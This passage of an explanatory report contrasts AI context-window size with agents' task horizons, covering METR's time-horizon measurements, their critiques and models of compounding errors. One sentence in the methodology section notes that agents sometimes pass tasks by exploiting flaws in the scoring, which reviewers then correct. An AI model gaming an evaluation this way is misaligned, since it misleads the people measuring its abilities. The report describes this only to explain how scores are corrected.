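# Context window versus task horizon: why a task can fit in an agent's input window and still be too long for it to finish reliably

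## Two separate limits: how much a model can read and how long it can work

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, has a context window, which is the largest amount of text it can take into account at once. A model that works on a job by itself, running commands and reading the results, also has a task horizon, which is the longest task it finishes at a stated success rate, such as 50%. The two limits have different causes, though people loosely describe both as how "long" a job the model can handle. A model can hold an entire task in its window with room to spare and still go wrong halfway through.

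### Tokens and the context window

Language models read and write text in tokens. A token can be a single character or a whole word, and long words are split into several tokens. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, 100 tokens are roughly 60 to 80 English words, so a million tokens is roughly 600,000 to 800,000 words, somewhat more than *War and Peace*.

The window must hold much more than a user's question. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for programmers who build on the Claude models, defines the window as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. Standing instructions, earlier messages, documents, images, tool descriptions and results, and the model's written thinking before it answers all count toward the limit. If the input alone is too big, Anthropic's servers reject the request, and if a recent model reaches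 the limit while it is writing, it stops there. Even when the text fits, the model may not use it well, since Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows.

The size of the window depends first of all on attention, the operation that transformers use to combine information from different tokens. Nearly all current language models are transformers. For every token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, then mixes together the corresponding values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query more closely. The model repeats this in each of its layers, often dozens of them. In each layer, a text of n tokens requires n(n + 1)/2 comparisons. That is about 112 million for 15,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million, so a text 67 times as long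 requires roughly 4,400 times as many comparisons.

A longer context also takes more memory. To avoid recomputing everything for each new token, the computers running the model store the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Suppose a model has 80 layers, and each layer runs several attention operations in parallel and so stores 8 keys and 8 values per token. If each key or value consists of 128 two-byte numbers, the model needs 80 × 16 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes, per token. A single conversation then takes about 5 gigabytes at 15,000 tokens and about 330 gigabytes at a million.

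A model also has to learn to use distant text. It tends to handle positions badly if they lie beyond the longest sequence it was trained on. Long training sequences are expensive for the reasons just given, and texts in which page 900 depends on page 3 are scarcer than short ones, so developers usually train on shorter sequences first and lengthen them later. They can also cut costs by, for example, letting some layers attend only to nearby tokens. The published size of a window is therefore partly an engineering choice and partly a commercial one.

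In late 2026 developers have mostly settled on a context window of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 1 million for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 200,000 (about 500 pages) for unlisted models in its chat service. A model's window can also vary by product. Claude Haiku 5.5 has a million tokens in chat but 500,000 in Cowork, another Anthropic product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output, and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory entry, gives the same figures for that model's successor. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) states a window of up to 1 million. For the newer Gemini 4 Argon, 杨 (2026), in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, gives about a million tokens,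 shared by input, thinking and output.

Prices only partly reflect what long inputs cost to process. OpenAI charges twice its usual rate for input and one and a half times its usual rate for output when a request exceeds 272,000 input tokens, while Anthropic charges its standard rate for long requests.

### Agents, steps and runs

On its own, a language model reads some text, writes a response and stops. An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, for example to run a program's tests. The harness, the software around the model, runs the tests and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the text again, with the new result at the end, and writes its next request. The loop continues until the model reports that the job is done or something stops it.

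A turn is one exchange with the model. A step is one action or update that later ones depend on. A turn can contain several steps, as when a model works out ten account balances in a single response. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the first instruction to success, failure or stopping. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, calls a run an "episode" and notes that it can span several sessions with a user if the system saves its state between them.

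The history of a run normally stays in the text the model reads, so the window fills as the run continues. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens, a hundred turns fill a 200,000-token window. Long tasks therefore tend to produce long texts, which is probably why people confuse the two limits. But the length of the task only loosely determines the length of the text, because the harness controls what the model sees. It can trim a huge error log to the few lines that matter, discard old tool results, or use compaction, which replaces the accumulated history with a shorter version so that the run can continue.

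Chen and colleagues describe a recurring finding in the literature that the harness, rather than the underlying model, often limits the length of task an agent can complete. The same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. A task horizon therefore belongs to a model and harness together, and a figure quoted for a model alone is incomplete.

### Task length and task horizon

Task length is the amount of dependent work a task needs, measured in steps or in the time a skilled person would take. An agent's task horizon is the longest task length it completes at a stated success rate. The definition needs the rate because an agent succeeds less often as tasks get longer, so its horizon is longer at 50% than at 80%.

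METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses task horizons in human working time and calls them time horizons. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 50% time horizon of two hours means the agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The two hours indicate how hard the task is, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

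Steps and human time are both imperfect measures of task length. The number of steps depends on the available tools, since an agent that can write and run a script may do in one step what would take a thousand by hand. METR says agents are fast partly because they often write code in one go where a person would work at it bit by bit. Human time avoids that problem, but it depends on the person. Someone who already knows a project will finish sooner than a newcomer, and METR's figures are closer to the newcomer's. Human time is probably more useful for comparing very different tasks, but steps make it easier to work out how a run fails, as long as it is clear what the agent has to do itself and what a tool does for it.

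### Long context, long horizon and long-term memory

Chen and colleagues argue that researchers use three terms almost interchangeably for things that have little to do with one another:

- Long context is a property of the model and the computers serving it: how many tokens the model can attend to at once.
- Long horizon is a property of the task: how many decisions, actions or interactions it requires one after another, whether or not the record of them fits in one window.
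- Long-term memory is a property of the whole system: whether information available at one step or session is still available at a later one. The information might sit word for word in the window, in an outside store that the agent can search, or in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Their "horizon" is what other writers would call task length, and this report uses "task length" from here on. They use "autonomy time" or "time horizon" for METR's measure of the agent.

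Each of these properties can occur without the others. A harness that summarises heavily can let an agent complete a task of many steps with a small window, though the summaries may omit an important detail. An assistant with an enormous window has no long-term memory if every session starts without information from earlier ones. Another assistant might remember its users' preferences between short chats, and so have long-term memory, without ever facing a long task.

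Leaving memory aside, the amount of input and the number of dependent steps give four combinations:

| | Few dependent steps | Many dependent steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Small input** | Translating a paragraph | Working out the balance of an account after each of 1,000 entries |
| **Large input** | Finding one clause in 2,000 pages of contracts | Debugging a large program in which each repair exposes another fault |

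A larger window helps with the contracts, which need about 800,000 tokens at a rate of 200,000 tokens per 500 pages. It may well help with the debugging, where the agent has to keep track of a lot of code and a long record of its own attempts. It doesn't help with the account, which already fits easily.

It isn't always obvious which of the two limits applies to a task. If an agent is given a thousand separate math problems that would each take a person an hour, METR counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. A thousand people could each take one problem without needing to know what the others had found.

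METR also does not count searching for a needle in a haystack of 10 million words as a long task. By Google's rule of thumb, that haystack is about 12.5 to 17 million tokens, more than ten times any of the windows listed above. But one can split the text into pieces, give each piece to a separate copy of the model, and collect the answers. METR's typical multi-hour task is the repeated debugging of a complex system, where every repair reveals another problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

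A task is long when its work can't be split into independent parts. Many real projects split only partly. A team can divide a piece of software among its members, but someone has to make the parts fit together, and that work depends on all the rest. Getting every one of a thousand independent problems right is still hard, but a mistake in one doesn't affect the other 999, and someone can find it and redo that problem alone.

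### An account with 1,000 entries

Tracking the balance of the account in the table is about as simple as a long task can be. The account has 1,000 entries in date order, each a line of about 15 tokens with a date, a name and an amount paid in or out. An agent has to write down the balance after each entry without using a calculator or a script. The only rule is that the bank refuses any payment the balance doesn't cover, which leaves the balance unchanged.

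The rule that the bank can refuse payments is there to keep the work from being split among agents. If the task were only addition, ten agents could each total a hundred entries, and an eleventh could combine the results. With the rule, an agent that starts at entry 501 needs the balance after entry 500 to know which of its payments go through.

The 1,000 entries take up 15,000 tokens, which is 7.5% of a 200,000-token window and 1.5% of a million-token one. If the agent uses another 15 tokens to write down each balance, the total rises to 30,000, still only 15% of the smaller window. Every entry stays in the window throughout the task, and the harness never has to summarise or discard anything.

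The agent can still get the final balance wrong. If it misreads entry 400, it carries a false balance into entry 401, and every balance after that is also wrong unless something later happens to cancel the error. This can happen even if the agent does each later calculation correctly. Replacing the 200,000-token window with a million-token one doesn't prevent this, because it only adds 800,000 tokens of unused space. Whether the final balance is right depends on how reliably the agent handles each entry and whether it notices its mistakes.

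## How a task horizon is measured, and where it stands

The account with 1,000 entries has an obvious length, but nobody can count the steps in a program repair until someone has done it. METR's method therefore begins by timing people as they do the tasks.

### From human working times to a horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a computer can score. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours of human work.

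METR measures how long a task is by paying skilled professionals to do it. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where it has no reliable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

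METR then picks a harness for the agent using a small, separate group of tasks, and runs the agent six independent times on every task in the main suite. (Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight runs per task for earlier models.) Each run is limited in time and total tokens. Afterwards, reviewers look for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct those scores.

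Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1, to the agent's successes and failures. If a task takes a person time t, the agent's chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

This is the usual logistic function of the logarithm of t, written without the logarithm. Here h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and b to the agent's results. The 80% horizon is the t at which p is 0.8, which equals h divided by 4^(1/b).

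The 80% horizon can be much shorter than the 50% one. METR's first report on GPT-5, in August 2025, gave 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as quoted on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two points imply a b of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 succeeds on 86% of 15-minute tasks, 36% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, and 26% of eight-hour tasks. Extending the curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because it would need many very short tasks, which are hard to design and to time people on, and partly because a few broken tasks could change the result a lot.

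An agent's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore complete some of the failed tasks of this length, but probably not most of them.

The formula does not include the size of the context window, which can affect h only by changing how many runs succeed. The same is true of the tools, the instructions and the rest of the harness. METR measured one such effect when it moved its evaluations from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that, on the same tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Of the five models compared,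 only o3 and GPT-4o had success rates that differed between the two by more than chance would explain, and both did better with Vivaria.

### From 50 minutes to a working week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method in March 2025 and estimated the task horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at about 50 minutes. A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put o3 at around 110 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024. METR's blog post announcing the work, also titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), says that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps, which is also how an agent would fail at the account.

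In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The new suite also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raised GPT-5's by 55%, to 214 minutes.

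The suite soon had too few hard tasks left. Estimating the 50% point requires long tasks that the agent fails, and the best agents were failing very few. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the number literally. The result still led Cotra to reconsider the January forecast that the title refers to, which was that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. On 8 May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

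METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give the success rate, but METR's headline figures are normally for 50%. If a working week is 40 hours, the best horizon doubled nearly three times in the year after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, and reached the top of Cotra's range before the year was over.

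In the update, METR also tested models' judgment, with less impressive results. It asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier, but there are too few such tasks to draw a trend line yet.

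Training is one likely reason for the difference. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to improve models at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check success automatically. A good choice of research direction is much harder to reward because its value might not be clear for months. A horizon of a working week therefore applies to work with checkable answers.

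### How much the human times matter

METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and estimated the human times for the rest. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November suite are also estimates. Errors in these estimates would cause errors in the horizons calculated from them.

METR's analysis treats the human time for each task as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the individual horizons were less certain. If METR's times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon might then be 17 hours or 92.

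The doubling time stays the same because an error of this kind multiplies every horizon by the same number. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, a rise from one hour to four becomes a rise from two hours to eight, which is still two doublings. An error that grows with the length of the task could change the trend. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, whose times would understate how long those tasks take everyone else. METR's public data can't rule this out.

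ErnestScribbler also found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's averages include only people who finished, and people who gave up would presumably have needed longer.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the assumption in METR's formula that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Without that assumption, Fithian estimated how difficulty rises with human time from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty rises fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both have improved tenfold on METR's chart.

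The flat stretch probably makes progress in 2024 look faster than it was. In the nine months or so between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's horizon grew roughly tenfold, from about 5 minutes to about an hour, and most of that growth was across the flat stretch. In the next nine months, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, it grew about fivefold, which is still a doubling every four months or so. The flat stretch can't explain away this recent growth, because all of it lies above 30 minutes, where Fithian finds METR's assumption close to right.

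### Window sizes and time horizons side by side

If larger context windows were what let agents do longer tasks, window size and time horizon should have risen together. The table lists several models' context windows, as published by their developers, and their 50% time horizons. The horizons up to Claude Opus 4.5 are METR's January 2026 estimates, Cotra gives the next, and the last is from Faisal.

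| Model | Released | Context window (tokens) | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k | March 2023 | 32,768 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4 1106 | November 2023 | 128,000 | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128,000 | about 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 200,000 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 400,000 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 200,000 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
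| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 200,000, or 1 million in a test version | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 1,050,000 | about a working week |

Both columns rise from top to bottom, but their increases don't match. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had about four times the window of GPT-4-32k and practically the same horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had the same window as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a horizon more than five times as long. GPT-5 had twice the window of Claude Opus 4.5 and a shorter horizon, though the confidence intervals for the two horizons overlap so much that GPT-5's could be the longer one.

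Gemini 1.5 Pro is even clearer evidence that window size doesn't determine the horizon. Google introduced it in early 2024 with a window of a million tokens, about the same as GPT-6 Astra's. METR's January 2026 table has no horizon for it, but GPT-4o, a leading model released a few months later, had a horizon of about 5 minutes. If window size determined the horizon, Gemini 1.5 Pro should have been able to do about a week's work, several hundred times as much as GPT-4o, but no model that year came close.

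This comparison is limited because the models differ in many ways besides their windows, and newer ones are also better trained. A very small window would stop an agent. GPT-2, from 2019, could take in 1,024 tokens, which is too few for a page of instructions and more than a couple of tool results. But above some minimum, a larger window seems to have made little difference to how METR's agents performed.

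A large window may not help much on METR's tasks, however, because they are self-contained and an agent often needs little accumulated information to finish one. An agent writing a decoder for an unfamiliar file format, for instance, can read all the sample files at the start and may not need them later while it tests its program. An engineer who spends the same amount of time fixing a bug in a large company's software relies on months of familiarity with the code. A large window, or a good memory system, would probably help much more on a suite of such bugs.

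METR agrees with much of this. It says that most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with existing code, and that it keeps its tasks self-contained so that they are fair to both people and agents. Its longer tasks, such as repeated debugging, still require some memory of earlier attempts. The table is therefore good evidence that larger windows did not drive the growth in agents' task horizons from minutes to days on self-contained software tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about work that depends on a large body of existing knowledge.

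### Success on delegated work

OpenAI has published estimates for the work its own researchers hand to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 18 November, sorts the tasks by how long a person would need, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Estimated human effort | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
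|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work affected success rates more than length did. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. That gap is 54 percentage points, compared with 11 between the two lengths in October.

These rates are far below what a horizon of a working week would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with the METR horizons expected for the same models, which he estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. At 80% success, the expected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal reports that Naam puts the internal horizons at only about 16 minutes for OpenAI,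 after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to score them, and that real work is messier.

The gap is real, but its size depends a lot on the choice of 80% as the success rate. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two October figures, with each band treated as a task at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, in line with Naam's figure, and a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes. The same method gives 13 minutes and 51 minutes for March. Between March and October, then, the 80% horizon hardly moved, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing much more slowly than the forecasts predict, but this is a good deal less true at 50% than at 80%.

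The 50% figures are also more reliable than the 80% figures. The shortest tasks in this calculation take two hours, so an 80% horizon of 16 minutes is a long extrapolation. That horizon also falls in the range where Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get harder as they get longer. If the same is true of tasks at OpenAI, a small change in the success rate could move the 80% horizon from a few minutes to half an hour.

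That still leaves a large gap, since a 40-hour week is 18 times as long as 2 hours 13 minutes. Naam's post lists three objections from critics, who say that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of other companies, and that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. The factor of 18 doesn't depend on the Epoch index, because METR tested GPT-6 Astra directly. Even if Anthropic is far ahead, that doesn't explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse on OpenAI's tasks than on METR's.

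Impossible tasks would change the estimates more. If 15% of the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated were impossible, the agents completed 54% of the possible two-to-four-hour tasks, not 46%. The same calculation then gives an 80% horizon of a little over half an hour, roughly double the earlier estimate, and a 50% horizon of about three and a half hours, an increase of more than half. Both are still well short of a week.

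Differences in how the human times were set may explain more of the gap. METR times people who are new to the task. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own staff, who know the code, then an hour in OpenAI's estimates represents more work than an hour in METR's. If newcomers take five times as long as insiders, METR's 40 hours would be 8 hours for an insider, and the gap would shrink from a factor of 18 to less than 4. Nobody has published the ratio for these tasks, so it isn't clear how much of the gap this explains.

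Some of the rest probably comes from stricter standards. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when it judges their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. A colleague may still send back code that passes every test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, applied a similar standard to six models on real tasks from the staff of Epoch AI, a research group. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, did the tasks as well as Epoch would expect of an employee.

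## How small error rates limit the length of a run

METR's curves show that agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. The simplest explanation is that each step has a small chance of error, and longer tasks have more steps.

### Compounding errors

Suppose an agent gets each entry in the account right with probability p. Its chance of getting two in a row right is p × p, and its chance of getting t in a row right is

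P(t) = p^t

To find the task horizon at a required success rate s, set p^t equal to s and take logarithms:

t = ln(s) / ln(p)

This assumes that every step has the same chance of error, regardless of what happened at the other steps. It also assumes that the agent never recovers, so one error ruins the run.

| Chance of error per step | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | All 1,000 entries right |
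|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (p = 0.99) | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 (p = 0.999) | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 (p = 0.9999) | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps | 90% |

An agent that makes one error per thousand entries gets the whole account right about 37% of the time. It averages one error per run, but some runs have two or three and others have none. Raising the per-entry accuracy p from 0.999 to 0.9999 makes every horizon ten times as long and lifts success on the account to 90%. The difference would barely show in a short test, because success over 20 entries rises only from 98.0% to 99.8%.

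Here too, the size of the context window could matter only by changing p.

Real agents can do better or worse than the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long workflows that call a series of software services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments on average when it did them one at a time, so the formula predicts that it would complete about 35% of 20-segment chains. It completed 72.7%. Part of the gap probably comes from the grading, which checks only the final result and the earlier results that later segments depend on, so some early mistakes don't affect the score. Failures also cluster, because an agent that handles the early segments in one simulated environment tends to handle the later ones too. In the extreme case, an agent that failed every segment in 5% of environments and none in the rest would pass 95% of segments and 95% of chains.

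*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared the formula with 23,392 runs by ten models and found some that did worse than it predicts. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which implies 33% on tasks four times as long, but it managed only 22.2%. This wasn't the general pattern, though. The ten models averaged 76.3% on short tasks, which by the same calculation gives about 34%, and they actually averaged 50.5%. (Averaging ten separate predictions would give somewhat more than 34%.)

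In the same work, GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of its short runs before completing the first subtask, but 25% of its very long ones. Accumulated errors from earlier subtasks can't explain this difference, because there were no earlier subtasks. The start of a task seems to be harder when the task is long.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this with chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. Each chain had a 24-step and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got all 24 of those steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one, which means average error rates of about 0.6% and 1.4% per step. In three further experiments, one of them on a model from another developer, the models also did worse on the shared steps when the task was longer. So p isn't a fixed property of the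 agent, and an error rate measured on short tasks may be too low for long ones.

### Ord's half-life and Hamilton's declining hazard

Nobody can count the steps in most of METR's tasks, but the same reasoning works with minutes of human time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of a fatal error in the next minute's worth of work is always the same if it has made none so far. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

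P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, which is also the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also predicts how much the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

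Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's logistic curve did, with one parameter instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any subtask means failing the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long people or machines survive:

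P(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale λ stretches or shrinks the whole curve, and the shape k determines how the hazard changes as tasks get longer. The hazard is constant when k is 1, which gives Ord's curve, but falls when k is below 1 and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Newer models had a lower hazard overall, but their k was no closer to the human value.

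In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He found it convincing that k was below 1 for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

GPT-5's results from August 2025 illustrate the difference. Its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes was 5.5 times its 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A constant hazard predicts a ratio of ln(0.5)/ln(0.8), or 3.1. The Weibull curve raises 3.1 to the power 1/k, so a k of about 0.67 gives the right ratio. The curves give quite different answers away from the 50% point:

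| Curve for GPT-5 | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, matched at 50% | 44 minutes | 2 minutes | 9% |
| Weibull, k = 0.67 | 25 minutes | 14 seconds | 20% |
| METR's logistic | 25 minutes | 29 seconds | 26% |

A declining hazard makes an agent look better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic curve and found that each fitted better for seven models. METR (2026) tested the Weibull curve in March and found that it predicted results on unseen groups of tasks about as well as the logistic. Ord notes that the Weibull fit can put the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic's figure, and the data don't show which estimate is right.

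GPT-5's ratio is weak evidence by itself. The LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* gives 95% confidence intervals of 1 to 4.5 hours for the 50% horizon and 8 to 65 minutes for the 80% horizon, so the 80% horizon of 44 minutes that a constant hazard predicts is well within the interval. The two horizons also aren't independent measurements. METR (2026) explained in a January post on the method's limits that both come from a single two-parameter curve, so results at one end affect estimates at the other.

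Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and those failures make the logistic curve shallower. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6 in its March analysis, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The ratio between the two fell from about 10 to less than 4.5. At least for this model, failures on short tasks caused much of the apparent decline in hazard.

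### Easy tasks, hard tasks and the declining curve

METR's curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones. It doesn't follow a single run from beginning to end, so even a perfectly measured decline wouldn't show that a run gets safer as it continues.

Suppose half the tasks at every length are hard, with a 2% chance of a fatal error per minute, and half are easy, with a 0.1% chance. The average chance per minute, or hazard, is 1.05% at the start. After an hour, about 30% of runs on hard tasks and 94% of runs on easy ones have survived, so hard tasks make up only 24% of the runs still going, and the average hazard is 0.56%. After four hours, nearly all the surviving runs are on easy tasks, and the average hazard has fallen by almost 90%, to 0.12%, even though the hazard hasn't changed in any task.

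Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao has since proved that if an agent's 80% horizon on METR's curve is no more than a quarter of its 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce exactly that curve. For GPT-5, the ratio is less than a fifth. A mixture of tasks with rising hazards can also produce the curve if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. In a simulation with a constant hazard in every task, Zhao fitted a Weibull curve to the pooled results and got a k of 0.53, which would ordinarily suggest a steep decline in hazard.

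METR's tasks do differ a great deal in how often a model solves them. METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third. If it had had a 50% chance of solving each task, all six runs would have had the same outcome on only about 3% of tasks, not two-thirds. Zhao cites a similar result from Nguyen and Fithian, who found that across METR's data as a whole, all the runs of a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if runs were independent.

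*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, estimated the difficulty of each task separately from its length. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at about 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but under a minute for tasks picked at random. A statistician who works with METR replied that the second figure is probably too low, because the analysis treats errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. His own statistical model put the 80% horizons of recent leading AI models at about twice METR's estimates. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but human time clearly leaves out much of what makes a task hard for an agent.

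Repeated runs of the same task can separate differences between tasks from changes during a run. If the hazard within each task is constant, four runs of a 15-minute task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally difficult hour-long task. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs should then be a quarter of its ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data, which found that this length was shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. This corresponds to a k of about 1.6, so total risk grows faster than task length, the opposite of what Hamilton's curve seemed to show.

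It still isn't clear that later minutes are more dangerous than earlier ones. The calculation assumes that the first 15 minutes of an hour-long task are as hard as a 15-minute task, and Zhao's arithmetic experiments include a case where a similar assumption fails. Risk would also grow faster than length if every minute of a long task, including the first, were harder than a minute of a short one. Either way, the declining curve is poor evidence that an agent becomes safer to leave alone once it has run for a while without failing.

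Hamilton suggests that humans' lower k may mean they correct errors better than models do. But as Ord points out, the human curve pools people of different abilities, which flattens it even if each person has a constant hazard.

### How much repairing errors helps

An agent that repairs some of its errors can go further than the compounding formula allows. Suppose it makes an error at each step with probability e, and notices and repairs a fraction r of its errors before they do any harm. The chance that a step leaves a lasting error is e(1 − r), so the horizon becomes

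t = ln(s) / ln(1 − e(1 − r))

For an agent that makes one error per thousand entries:

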